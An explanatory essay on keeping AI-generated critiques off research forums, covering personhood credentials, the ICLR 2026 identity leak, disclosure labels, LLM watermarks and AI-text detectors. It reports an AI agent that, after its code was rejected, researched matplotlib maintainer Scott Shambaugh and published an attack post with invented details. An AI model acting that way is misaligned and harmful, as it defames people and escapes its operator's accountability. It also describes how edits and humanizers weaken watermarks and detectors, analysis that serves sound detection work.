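*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) examines a way to limit accounts without collecting names. A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to one real person. Co-author Tobin South says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that people can prove they are human "without revealing anything else about" their identity.

Suppose Ana wants to comment on a forum that accepts such credentials. She first visits an issuer, such as a government office, a university or a company. The issuer checks that she is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, perhaps by looking at her passport. Her phone creates a secret number and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys, while the secret number stays on her phone.

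When Ana joins the forum, her phone sends it a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof shows that she holds the secret behind one of the keys on the list, without showing which key. If the list has a million keys, the forum learns only that she is one of a million people. The issuer takes no part in this step, so it doesn't find out that she has joined.

The phone also computes a pseudonym:

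pseudonym = H(secret, name of forum).

H is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The same secret and forum always give the same pseudonym, so the forum will notice if Ana tries to open a second account. If it bans her, she can't come back under a new name. On any other site the formula gives an unrelated pseudonym. Two sites can't discover from their pseudonyms that she uses both, even if the issuer helps them, although her writing style or internet address might still reveal it.

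A forum could also put the paper into the formula:

pseudonym = H(secret, name of forum, paper).

Ana would then have one identity under each paper, and nobody could connect her comments on different papers. This would be similar to what some PubPeer users do when they take a new pseudonym for every post, but it would still prevent one person from posing as eight objectors. However, the forum could no longer ban her everywhere at once, and she couldn't build up a reputation.

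The limit on accounts applies to each issuer separately, so if the forum accepts three issuers, Ana can have three accounts. That is still far better than three hundred, and each additional issuer reduces the others' power. A single issuer could exclude people from any discussion that required its credential, by refusing to issue one or by cancelling it. It could also invent people and give their credentials to its own commenters, which is a real worry if the issuer is a government with an interest in the research. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers for reasons of this kind.

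Thieves can take a credential by stealing the secret stored on someone's phone. People selling or renting out their own credentials may be a bigger problem for research forums, because most holders will never want to comment on a paper and lose nothing by letting someone else use theirs. If each credential cost $50, eight fake critics would cost $400. That would deter a prankster, but not a company whose product a paper has criticised. Credentials that expire are worth less to thieves and buyers, but Ana then has to enrol again every year or two.

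The best-known deployment is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its enrolment device photographs people's irises to check that they haven't registered before. World opened in six American cities in May 2025, the same month that Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya. European Union law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and this could carry a personhood credential. Research forums probably won't build such systems themselves, but they may be able to accept credentials that their users already have for other reasons.

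### Verified people can paste AI text too

All of these checks concern the account holder, so a professor who has shown a passport and holds a personhood credential can still post a critique written by a chatbot.

Fake accounts can't explain the AI-generated reviews at ICLR, because its organisers know who the reviewers are. They counted 18,054 reviewers for the 2026 conference, and even the lower of the two detector estimates in the previous section implies that these reviewers submitted thousands of fully AI-generated reviews. The medical researchers who suddenly began to publish dozens of letters a year also did so under their own names.

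Identity checks help more when one person is responsible for many of the posts. Suppose a forum receives 200 AI-written critiques in a month. If one person posted them all through 200 accounts, limiting each person to one account and two critiques a month would cut the total to two. If 200 people each posted one, the same limits would change nothing. The per-account counts from the previous section would be identical in both cases, with one critique from each of 200 accounts, but a search for repeated phrases and objections might tell them apart.

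Identity checks also make it harder for people to evade penalties by returning under another name. For example, ICLR drops reviewers from its pool if area chairs repeatedly flag their reviews as low-quality, and arXiv can suspend authors for a year for submitting unchecked AI output.

### What the OpenReview leak cost

A forum can keep critics anonymous to readers while recording who they are. OpenReview does this for conference reviewing, and its record leaked during ICLR 2026.

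OpenReview had introduced the flaw at the start of the period in which authors reply to their reviews, about three weeks before someone extracted the names. The names included those of authors and area chairs as well as reviewers, for a large share of the submissions. As soon as the names were released, ICLR began to receive reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and reviewers felt under pressure to change their scores. An author who knows a reviewer's name can offer a favour for a higher score or threaten to retaliate for a low one. Many of the reported cases came from people outside the ICLR community.

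The organisers couldn't make the names secret again, so they tried to make sure the pressure had no effect. They returned every review score to its value before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and assigned a new area chair to each submission. ICLR gave the new chairs substantially more time, because they had to read the discussion so far and judge how it would have ended. It also investigated the reported cases, banned the members of its community who were responsible and rejected their submissions.

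Authors who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost that increase and had to hope the new chair would also find the exchange convincing. ICLR thinks the approach worked because acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. That is reassuring about the programme as a whole, but it can't show whether the new chairs made the right decision on any particular paper. It also doesn't measure how the leak may have affected reviewers, some of whom may be less willing to criticise a powerful group next time.

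ICLR had to collect names despite the risk, because a conference needs to know who its reviewers are to match them with papers and keep them away from their friends' and rivals' work. A public comment section doesn't assign papers to commenters, so it has much less need for names. If it used personhood credentials, a thief would find only pseudonyms. Even without them, a forum can check an institutional address at sign-up, record that the person passed, and delete the address. It then couldn't pass on a complaint to the commenter's employer, which seems a reasonable trade-off on a site that exists partly to protect junior critics.

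### Who answers for an agent's account

In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses an LLM to act on its own over long periods, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs with about 130 million downloads a month. Like many open-source projects, matplotlib had been receiving a surge of poor AI-generated code, so its maintainers began requiring each contribution to come with a person who could show that they understood it. Shambaugh applied this rule when he closed the agent's code change, which it had submitted from an account called MJ Rathbun.

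In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh describes what followed. The agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, then published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom." The post presented invented details as fact. A person who found it might ask Shambaugh about it, but he worries more about other software finding it, such as a chatbot an employer uses to screen job applicants. Forum moderators are in much the same position. They turn down contributions every day, mostly as volunteers, and some may decide the work isn't worth the risk of a public attack.

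When Shambaugh wrote the post, nobody had said who owned the agent. People run this kind of agent on their own computers, using free software and a mixture of commercial and open models, so no AI company could have switched it off. GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, allows automated accounts if a human sets them up and takes responsibility for what they do. But that person only has to supply a valid email address, so the rule doesn't ensure that anyone can find them. Shambaugh reported in a follow-up post that the operator did later come forward, but a forum can't count on that happening.

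A personhood credential would have solved part of the problem. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could use one to show that it acts for a real person. The site could then have banned the operator and every other agent they ran, but it still couldn't have told Shambaugh whom to hold responsible. Naming the operator requires a check that records names, and those records could leak.

A forum that admits agents can at least require each agent's account to link to its operator's. It should count the agent's posts towards the operator's limit and suspend both accounts if the agent breaks the rules, even if the operator didn't ask for the offending post. Shambaugh thinks it more than likely that nobody told the agent to write the attack. If so, nobody would have been accountable for it under a rule that held operators responsible only for their instructions.

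## Marking which text came from an AI

An identity check can confirm that a real person posted a critique, but not whether that person wrote it. A provenance mark is a label, signature or signal that shows where a text came from. A person can add one by declaring that they used an LLM, or the LLM's maker can build one into the model's output. Declarations are easy to make and can describe exactly what the LLM did, but a dishonest reviewer can leave them out. A built-in mark doesn't depend on the reviewer's honesty, but it shows only that a particular company's model was involved, and very few moderators have the tools to read it.

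### PREreview's declaration rule

PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints, expanded its AI policy on 29 October 2026. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) explains why. Some reviews seemed to come from an AI, but nobody had declared it. Other reviewers declared their AI use properly but published several reviews very quickly.

PREreview now requires reviewers to declare AI use if they asked a model to review any part of a preprint or dataset, or to structure a whole review. They must also declare using AI to review work outside their expertise, to review many papers rapidly, or to clean up or translate the language of all their reviews. They don't have to declare occasional help with polishing a few sentences. PREreview also tells reviewers never to give a model an entire preprint and ask it for a review, partly because the text might end up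 in training data without the authors' consent.

When a reviewer declares using AI, PREreview puts an "AI-supported review" label near the top of the review, where readers will see it before they start, and a fuller declaration below the text. It publishes the review under CC0, which places it in the public domain, and leaves it off the reviewer's ORCID record, because it feels unable to credit a person accurately as the author once AI has generated some of the content. The site's code of conduct doesn't necessarily rule out using AI, but it does require reviewers to declare it.

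The exemption for grammar help exists because PREreview worries that a declaration would bias authors and editors against reviewers who write in English when it isn't their preferred language. This is a good reason, but the exemption is too narrow to prevent that bias. A Brazilian researcher who has a chatbot correct the English in every review must declare it, and gets the same label as someone who asked the chatbot what was wrong with the paper. The earlier rule, which PREreview (2025) introduced with its first declaration form, exempted translation and other language editing altogether. The site now encourages people to review in whatever language they are comfortable with, though a review in Portuguese may find fewer readers.

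### What a label costs an honest reviewer

A reviewer who declares AI use on PREreview gives up an entry on their ORCID record and probably loses some of their readers' trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a forum can't prevent this loss by making everyone declare AI use.

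In most studies of labelled news, an AI label made readers trust the text less or think it less accurate, though some studies found no significant effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. According to the research review in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), labels made headlines seem less accurate whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. A forum's readers might likewise discount a sound objection as much as a mistaken one. The same review describes a study in which readers trusted labelled articles less even though they rated them accurate and fair. The effect was weaker when the articles disclosed their sources.

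Labels can also change how people read unlabelled comments. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises evidence that when only some items carry a warning, readers find the others more credible, even if they know how the labelling works. Suppose LLMs helped with 30 of a forum's 100 reviews, but reviewers declare this for only ten. Then 20 of the 90 unlabelled reviews (22%) also involved an LLM, and readers may trust those 20 more than they would have without any labels.

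None of these experiments tested scientific reviews. An expert can check an objection instead of relying on the label, but a hurried area chair may not.

Now consider a reviewer who cares only about their own interests. If the label costs them L, getting caught without one costs P, and the chance of getting caught is c, they will declare only if

c × P > L.

At ICLR, authors publicly challenged fewer than 2% of the reviews that an LLM probably wrote. If the chance of being caught, c, is 2%, the penalty has to be more than 50 times as bad as the label, compared with more than five times if c is 20%. The real threshold is lower because most reviewers also have a conscience, but the ICML surveys suggest that conscience alone leaves a lot of AI use undeclared.

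Halving the disadvantage of labelling AI text has the same effect in this formula as doubling the chance of getting caught, and it is usually easier. It also avoids the harm that a heavier penalty would do to people whom a forum wrongly accuses. A forum could let reviewers keep full credit when the judgements are their own, and ask them to describe what the LLM did ("I found the problems, a chatbot rewrote my notes, and I checked the result"). Similarly, the *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a conference on quantum information, permits AI assistance and requires reviewers to disclose its nature and extent in a field on the review form. This disclosure relies on reviewers' honesty, as do LessWrong's labelled blocks for AI text and the labels on the Effective Altruism Forum.

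Authors have more reason to hide their use of AI if moderators use declarations to decide what to remove. In announcing SocArXiv's new AI policy, its director, Philip Cohen, says the policy's goals include reducing the volume of LLM-generated content and encouraging honest disclosure. These goals conflict if authors believe that disclosure leads to rejection.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical signal that an LLM's maker builds into the model's output to make it recognisable later. The signal lies in the model's many choices between words that would do equally well, not in hidden characters.

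An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple way to influence the draw in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023):

1. A secret key and the preceding text determine a random split of the vocabulary. A fraction γ of the tokens go on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list".
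2. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
3. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the program makes a new split for the following one.

Suppose the model is describing the weather and gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of 50% each. If only "grey" is green and δ is 2, the odds of "grey" rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and its probability rises to 88%. Elsewhere in the text, the lists will differ and may favor "overcast". The watermark has little effect where only one answer is right. If the model is completing "2 + 2 =" and gives "4" a probability of 99.9%, then "4" stays above 99% even when it is red and every alternative is green.

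To test a text, someone with the key reconstructs the list for each position and counts the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about a fraction γ of the time, because the lists are random, as *BiMark* (2025) explains. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. With γ = 0.25, a comment of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 × 200) ≈ 6.1. If the detector counts 90, then z = (90 − 50) / 6.1 ≈ 6.5. This is well above the threshold of z > 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss, which in theory flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

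Shorter comments are harder to detect. With the same 45% of green tokens, a 50-token comment has a z of only about 3.3, and it would need at least 75 tokens to reach the threshold. Editing also weakens the signal, because each word a person substitutes replaces one the model generated and changes the green lists for the words that follow.

### The watermarks in use

Gemini uses Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how it works. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking score for each candidate, and the candidates compete in a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. A detector with the key recalculates the scores of the tokens in a text and checks whether their average is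 suspiciously high.

The simplest version has two candidate words, each with a score of 0 or 1. If the words are different, the winner scores 1 unless both scored 0, so it scores 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time in ordinary text. If both candidates are the same word, the tournament makes no difference and leaves no signal. Because every candidate comes from the model's probabilities, the watermark can't put a strange word into a sentence.

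Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. This is evidence against many users' objection that watermarks would make the writing worse. On code, the watermark lowered one model's correctness by about three percentage points, and detection was barely better than guessing. A critique that consists mostly of code or equations may therefore carry little of the watermark.

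Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. A reply on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, confirms that text from the Gemini API has it too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermark for all the newest Claude models and many older ones, worldwide.

OpenAI has been more cautious. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company announced in October that eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union would carry its own watermark, textGrain, within weeks. Business customers elsewhere can turn it on, but it isn't a global default. A reviewer in Lisbon and another in Boston could therefore give ChatGPT the same request and post what it writes, and only the Lisbon reviewer's text would have a watermark to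 detect.

According to OpenAI's figures for psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate (the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged) of 1%. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

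Most moderators can't run any of these tests. OpenAI considers applications for its detector from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Anthropic offers a private preview of its detector to eligible groups, including independent researchers, fact-checkers and educational organisations. A journal or a university-run forum might qualify, but it would still need a separate detector for each company. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026), Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early version of the technique in 2022, calls the lack of effective detection tools for the public disappointing. Even specialists can struggle to tell whether a model has a watermark without the key, as Desyatirikov found with Claude in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026).

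Some models don't have watermarks. Anyone who runs an LLM on their own computer controls how it samples tokens, so the model's developer can't ensure that the output carries a mark. Suppose 40% of the AI-written comments on a forum come from watermarked models and a detector finds 80% of those. The forum would identify 32% of its AI-written comments, and moderators could conclude very little about a comment from the absence of a match.

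### What a match proves

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that green-list watermarks often lack the known false positive rate that their arithmetic seems to guarantee, and that ordinary AI detectors can't offer. One problem is that the guaranteed rate is usually an average over all possible keys, whereas a company picks one key and uses it for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a company that draws a bad key will wrongly flag 10% of human writing.

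The other problem is that detectors whose threshold was set by testing samples of unmarked text can make more errors on a different kind of writing. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, every SynthID-Text key that Dao and colleagues tried exceeded that rate on Python code. They tested their own reconstruction of textGrain, since OpenAI's detector isn't public, and found that its average rate stayed near 1% but some keys did considerably worse. If a forum tests 1,000 human-written comments, a rate of 1% means ten false accusations and a rate of 5% means 50. For schemes whose guarantee holds on average, Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold, though it will miss some marked text. They also advise caution wherever a false accusation would do serious harm.

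Even a correct match doesn't prove that an LLM made the judgements. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) acknowledges that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude only corrects a review's grammar, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a reviewer who thinks a paper through in Portuguese and has Claude translate the result will post a fully watermarked review, just like someone who let Claude do the thinking. PREreview's label has the same problem, but a reviewer can't add an explanation to a watermark. A forum that gets a match should ask the reviewer how they used the model before deciding anything.

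### What European law requires

Companies introduced most of these watermarks because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets separate duties for companies that provide generative AI and for those who publish its output. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

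The EU AI Act requires providers to make their systems' output machine-readably marked and detectable as AI-generated. An amendment that came into force on 27 July gave them extra time for systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Act exempts proofreading from the marking duty, but Claude's watermark also covers proofread text (Stan, 2026).

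Around 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the code's watermarking provision covers free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Many forum comments are shorter than that.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) says the duty to label published text covers AI-generated or manipulated text "published on matters of public interest". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text* adds that the duty covers only text that informs the public. No label is needed if the text has had genuine, documented human review or editorial control by someone with ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. Text from before the rules took effect is also exempt, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

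A chatbot's critique of a vaccine trial could plausibly fall under this duty if someone posted it without reading it. But a named reviewer who checked the critique, recorded the check and took legal responsibility for the text could probably rely on the exception. A critique of a proof in abstract algebra would probably not count as a matter of public interest, so the duty would not apply. Forums that want to know about AI use in their reviews will have to write their own disclosure rules.

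### Signed files and writing histories

Companies can also attach information about a file's origin to the file itself. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. For example, the software that makes an image records which tool produced it and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A signed record is much stronger evidence than a watermark because it doesn't rest on a statistical pattern, and it can hold more detail.

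The signed C2PA record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that people can strip it out, and that uploads, format changes and screenshots can destroy it by accident. Text is especially vulnerable because a reviewer who copies a paragraph from a signed document into a comment box copies only the words, not the record. C2PA may help a forum check a figure attached to a critique, but it is almost no help in checking the critique's text.

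A reviewer can also try to prove that they wrote something themselves. Google Docs and similar editors save a version history, and some writing tools record individual keystrokes. In these records, a review written and revised over three evenings looks different from 600 words pasted in at once. Such a record is good evidence against a careless accusation, and keeping it takes the reviewer almost no effort if the editor saves it automatically.

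A document's edit history can show how a review was typed, but it is weaker evidence of who did the thinking. Someone can read a chatbot's answer on one screen and type it into another, and a program can imitate a human typist's pauses and corrections. An honest reviewer may have no history to show because they dictated the review, worked on paper or used a plain text editor. The history may also reveal an anonymous critic's name, working hours and accusations they deleted. A forum should therefore accept these records from people who want to clear themselves, preferably through one moderator who keeps them private, and should not treat a missing record as a sign of guilt.

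## Judging authorship with AI-text detectors

When a review carries no declaration or readable watermark, and its author has no writing history to show, a moderator can judge authorship only from the text. The best detectors now rarely mistake unaided human writing for AI text, but they are less reliable on AI-polished reviews, which many conferences allow.

### How a trained detector works

To train a detector, developers collect many texts by people and have LLMs write a counterpart to each. A neural network then learns to tell the two kinds apart. Because the texts in each pair are about similar subjects, the network has to rely on differences in the writing. Pangram and its commercial rival GPTZero both learned from such pairs. EditLens, the Pangram model used for the ICLR scan, also learned to estimate how much AI editing has changed a text from its human original. It makes this estimate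 for a new review without access to the original.

Some open-source detectors, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, don't need labelled examples. They use a language model to measure how predictable a text's words are, because LLM text tends to be more predictable than human text.

According to NeurIPS, Pangram splits a long document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those with an estimate above 0.75. The score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper with 15 of its 20 windows flagged scores 75%. Most conference reviews fit into one window, so their result depends on a single estimate.

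An estimate of 0.9 isn't the chance that a particular reviewer broke the rules, which depends partly on how many reviewers do.

### What a small error rate does at scale

Suppose people wrote 60,000 of a conference's reviews without any AI. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags 60 of them, and one with a rate of 1% flags 600. If LLMs wrote another 15,000 reviews and the detector catches 95% of those, it flags 14,250 correctly. Even at the 1% rate, 96% of its flags are correct, but people still face false accusations over 600 reviews.

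When AI-written reviews are rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags are wrong. In the table, we again assume that the detector catches 95% of AI-written reviews.

| Share of reviews that an LLM wrote | Correct flags at a 0.1% false positive rate | Correct flags at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 5% | 98% | 83% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 9% |

A detector that works well at a large machine-learning conference could be wrong half the times it flags a comment on a small forum where almost everyone writes their own.

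Pangram reports a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and independent tests broadly support it. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas audited four detectors. They propose that an institution first set a cap on false positives, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors under that cap. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, only Pangram met such a standard with all four of the LLMs Jabarian and Imas tried. They also recommend auditing detectors regularly, because LLMs and the tools for disguising their output keep changing.

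Tests from 2026 gave similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero misclassified any of 200 human texts, though a sample that small can't rule out a false positive rate of 1.5%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, which puts the true rate below about 0.11%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a newer version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and it flagged two.

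These low rates apply to the label for AI-generated text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found that Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" results also counted as AI use. A forum that cites the low rate should act only on the AI-generated label.

Detectors that avoid false positives miss more AI text. In the study of abstracts, Pangram labelled between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field, and the rate varied strongly with the LLM version. A venue that bans all AI use would count these as errors, while one that allows polishing might be content to let many of them through.

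### AI-polished reviews

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. People wrote 3,499 of these for conferences between 2013 and 2017, before chatbots, and seven LLMs produced the rest with different amounts of human input. Some LLM reviews were based on the paper and reviewing instructions alone, while others expanded a person's key points. For the polished reviews, the LLM saw only a finished human review and had to improve its language without changing the content.

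The table gives the results for the newer LLMs and more varied prompts. A text counts as flagged by Pangram or GPTZero only if the detector labels it "AI", not "Mixed".

| Detector | AI-written reviews flagged | AI-polished reviews flagged | Human-written reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | about 70% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
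| LogLikelihood | about 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | about 22% | 0.1% | 0% |

Binoculars and LogLikelihood rarely flag honest reviewers, but they miss most AI-written reviews. Pangram does far better overall, and almost all of its remaining errors affect people who polished their reviews. If 20,000 of the 60,000 honest reviewers in the earlier example had polished theirs, Pangram would falsely flag 620 of them at a rate of 3.1%. It would falsely flag only eight of the other 40,000 at the 0.02% rate from the study of abstracts.

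The risk depends on which LLM a reviewer uses and how they prompt it, which they may not think about. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 polished and 5.5% of those that Qwen-3-30B polished. LLMs also tended to add new content if the reviewer attached the paper, didn't tell the LLM to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. Pangram labelled about 20% of such reviews "AI". Saha and colleagues advise reviewers to give clear instructions and check the output.

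When an LLM expanded a person's key points into a full review, Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI". The LLM was also given the paper and wrote about four words for each word of the key points, so it probably added some judgements of its own, but the main assessment still came from the person. Pangram estimated that 21% of ICLR reviews were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues doubt that figure, partly because it may include many reviews like these.

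Other detectors can flag polished reviews much more often. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) tested one called MELD, which flagged 0.1% of 110,080 human reviews from before 2023 but 39.5% of reviews that an LLM had polished while keeping every point. GigaCheck, a second detector in the same study, flagged 7.7% of the polished reviews, but it caught only 65.6% of the fully AI-written ones, while MELD caught them all. A newer detector, described in *SnapJudge* (2026), flagged none of Saha and colleagues' human reviews and nearly all the AI-written ones, but it also often flagged polished reviews.

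Some reviewers may use a "humanizer", a program that paraphrases text to evade detection. When Saha and colleagues ran reviews through a popular one, Pangram labeled only 44.6% of the fully AI-written reviews "AI", down from 100% without humanizing, although it labeled another 48.2% "Mixed". Honest reviewers who use a humanizer may be more likely to be falsely flagged. GPTZero's false positive rate on polished reviews rose from 3% to 65.6% after humanizing.

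### Writers whose first language is not English

In 2023, Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues published the best-known warning about language bias in detectors, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. On average, the seven detectors they tested wrongly flagged more than half of 91 English essays written for the TOEFL language test as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because the detectors relied heavily on how predictable the text was. People with smaller English vocabularies use more common words, which are easier for a language model to predict.

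Current trained detectors don't seem to make this mistake nearly as often with researchers. Emi reported that Pangram classed none of ICLR's 13,161 reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated. If people writing in a second language wrote a third of those reviews, finding no errors in about 4,400 reviews implies an error rate below roughly 0.07% for that group. This evidence is indirect. The one-third share is a guess, Pangram may have trained on some of the reviews, and ICLR reviewers probably write more fluent English than the average TOEFL candidate. A direct test would compare error rates by reviewers' first language.

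Even if a detector treats all unaided writing alike, it can disadvantage second-language writers because they have more reason to use AI for their English. Suppose 10% of 1,000 native speakers and 60% of 1,000 second-language reviewers polish their reviews with AI. At Pangram's 3.1% error rate on polished text, about three native speakers and 19 second-language reviewers would be falsely accused.

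Saha and colleagues found that detectors also wrongly flagged a noticeable share of human reviews that an LLM had translated. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the tool's scope. A forum that encourages people to draft in their own language and translate with a chatbot therefore shouldn't use a Pangram result against them. Detection is also weaker in languages other than English. Pangram 4 caught about 71% of the machine-written texts in the web study's non-English test set, so an AI-written review in Portuguese may be more likely to go undetected than one in English.

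### Comparing claims instead of wording

A reviewer might notice that some of a paper's test questions also appear in its training data, and have an LLM translate her notes into English. If several LLMs review the same paper and none of them mentions the overlap, that is some evidence that a person found it. If her review instead makes the same five complaints as the LLMs' reviews, she may have let an LLM judge the paper for her.

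*Sem-Detect*, published in May 2026, turns this idea into a detector. It works in four steps:

1. Three LLM-written reviews of the same paper, with the same score as the review under examination, serve as references.
2. An LLM splits all the reviews into single claims. The detector keeps the evaluations, suggestions and questions, and drops passages that merely summarize the paper.
3. Another model turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each claim in the review, the program finds the most similar claim in the references.
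4. A classifier combines five measures of the claims with four measures of the wording, and labels the review human-written, LLM-refined or AI-generated.

The most useful measure is the average similarity of a review's claims to their closest matches. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median was about 0.73 for AI-generated reviews and 0.64 for both human and LLM-refined ones. Refining human reviews with an LLM changed their wording without making their claims less distinctive.

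The Sem-Detect dataset covers 800 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, with 3,065 human reviews, 12,332 LLM-refined versions and 6,768 AI-generated reviews. A fifth of the papers were used for testing. The detector correctly identified about 91% of the AI-generated reviews and 92% of the refined ones, but it labelled 35% of the human reviews as LLM-refined. That error does no harm where polishing is allowed, but under a complete ban it would lead to false accusations against many reviewers who hadn't used AI.

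Sem-Detect has a less impressive record on false accusations. It labeled 0.66% of human reviews and just under 3.5% of refined ones as AI-generated. Pangram's rates in Saha and colleagues' test were 0% and 3.1%. The two tests used different reviews, so they don't show that Pangram is safer, but they also give no reason to think that comparing claims has solved the problem. Among 60,000 unaided reviews, a rate of 0.66% would mean about 400 false accusations. Sem-Detect also detected only 67% of AI-generated reviews when they came from LLMs it hadn't been trained on. It labeled most of the rest as refined reviews, which is a safer error than a false accusation.

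Li, Duarte and Li (2026), two of whom also worked on Sem-Detect, take the idea further in *PEERREVEAL*. Their detector, PeerReveal, uses a neural network that processes the review's claims alongside the LLMs' claims and learns which relationships between them matter, instead of reducing the comparison to a few averages. They also trained a small LLM to write reviews that fool detectors, then used its output as extra training material.

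PeerReveal was tested on 5,430 reviews from machine learning, *Nature Communications*, and the psychology and social science papers of the journal *PeerJ*. An automated search selected ways of generating and rewriting reviews with AI that made them hard to detect. PeerReveal identified 91.4% of the AI-generated reviews, but it also labeled 8.4% of AI-rewritten reviews and 1.7% of human ones as AI-generated. The rate for rewritten reviews is high partly because the LLM rebuilt each review from notes instead of polishing its sentences. The human reviews were not altered to make detection harder. If 60,000 people each submitted a review they had written themselves, an error rate of 1.7% would mean wrongly flagging about 1,000 of them.

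A stricter threshold reduces these errors. When PeerReveal was set to wrongly flag only 1% of the human and rewritten reviews combined, it caught 61% of the AI-generated ones. EditLens caught almost none at the same error rate. But RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier that doesn't compare claims, caught 73% after training on the same extra material. Much of the improvement at strict thresholds seems to come from harder training examples. Comparing claims helped more with telling all three kinds of review apart. But on Saha and colleagues' data, PeerReveal scored only slightly higher than RoBERTa on that task (67.8 against 66.6 out of 100).

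Comparing claims is still more relevant to a forum, because it examines what the reviewer objected to. But it has weaknesses. If a paper omits an obvious comparison, a careful person and an LLM will both complain about it. Neither test set includes reviews in which a person reworded an LLM's judgements, which is an easy way to break the rules. A forum comment may have only one or two claims to compare, far fewer than the dozen a review may contain. The method is also expensive. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 submissions, so it would have needed almost 59,000 reference reviews, and more where human reviewers gave a paper different scores.

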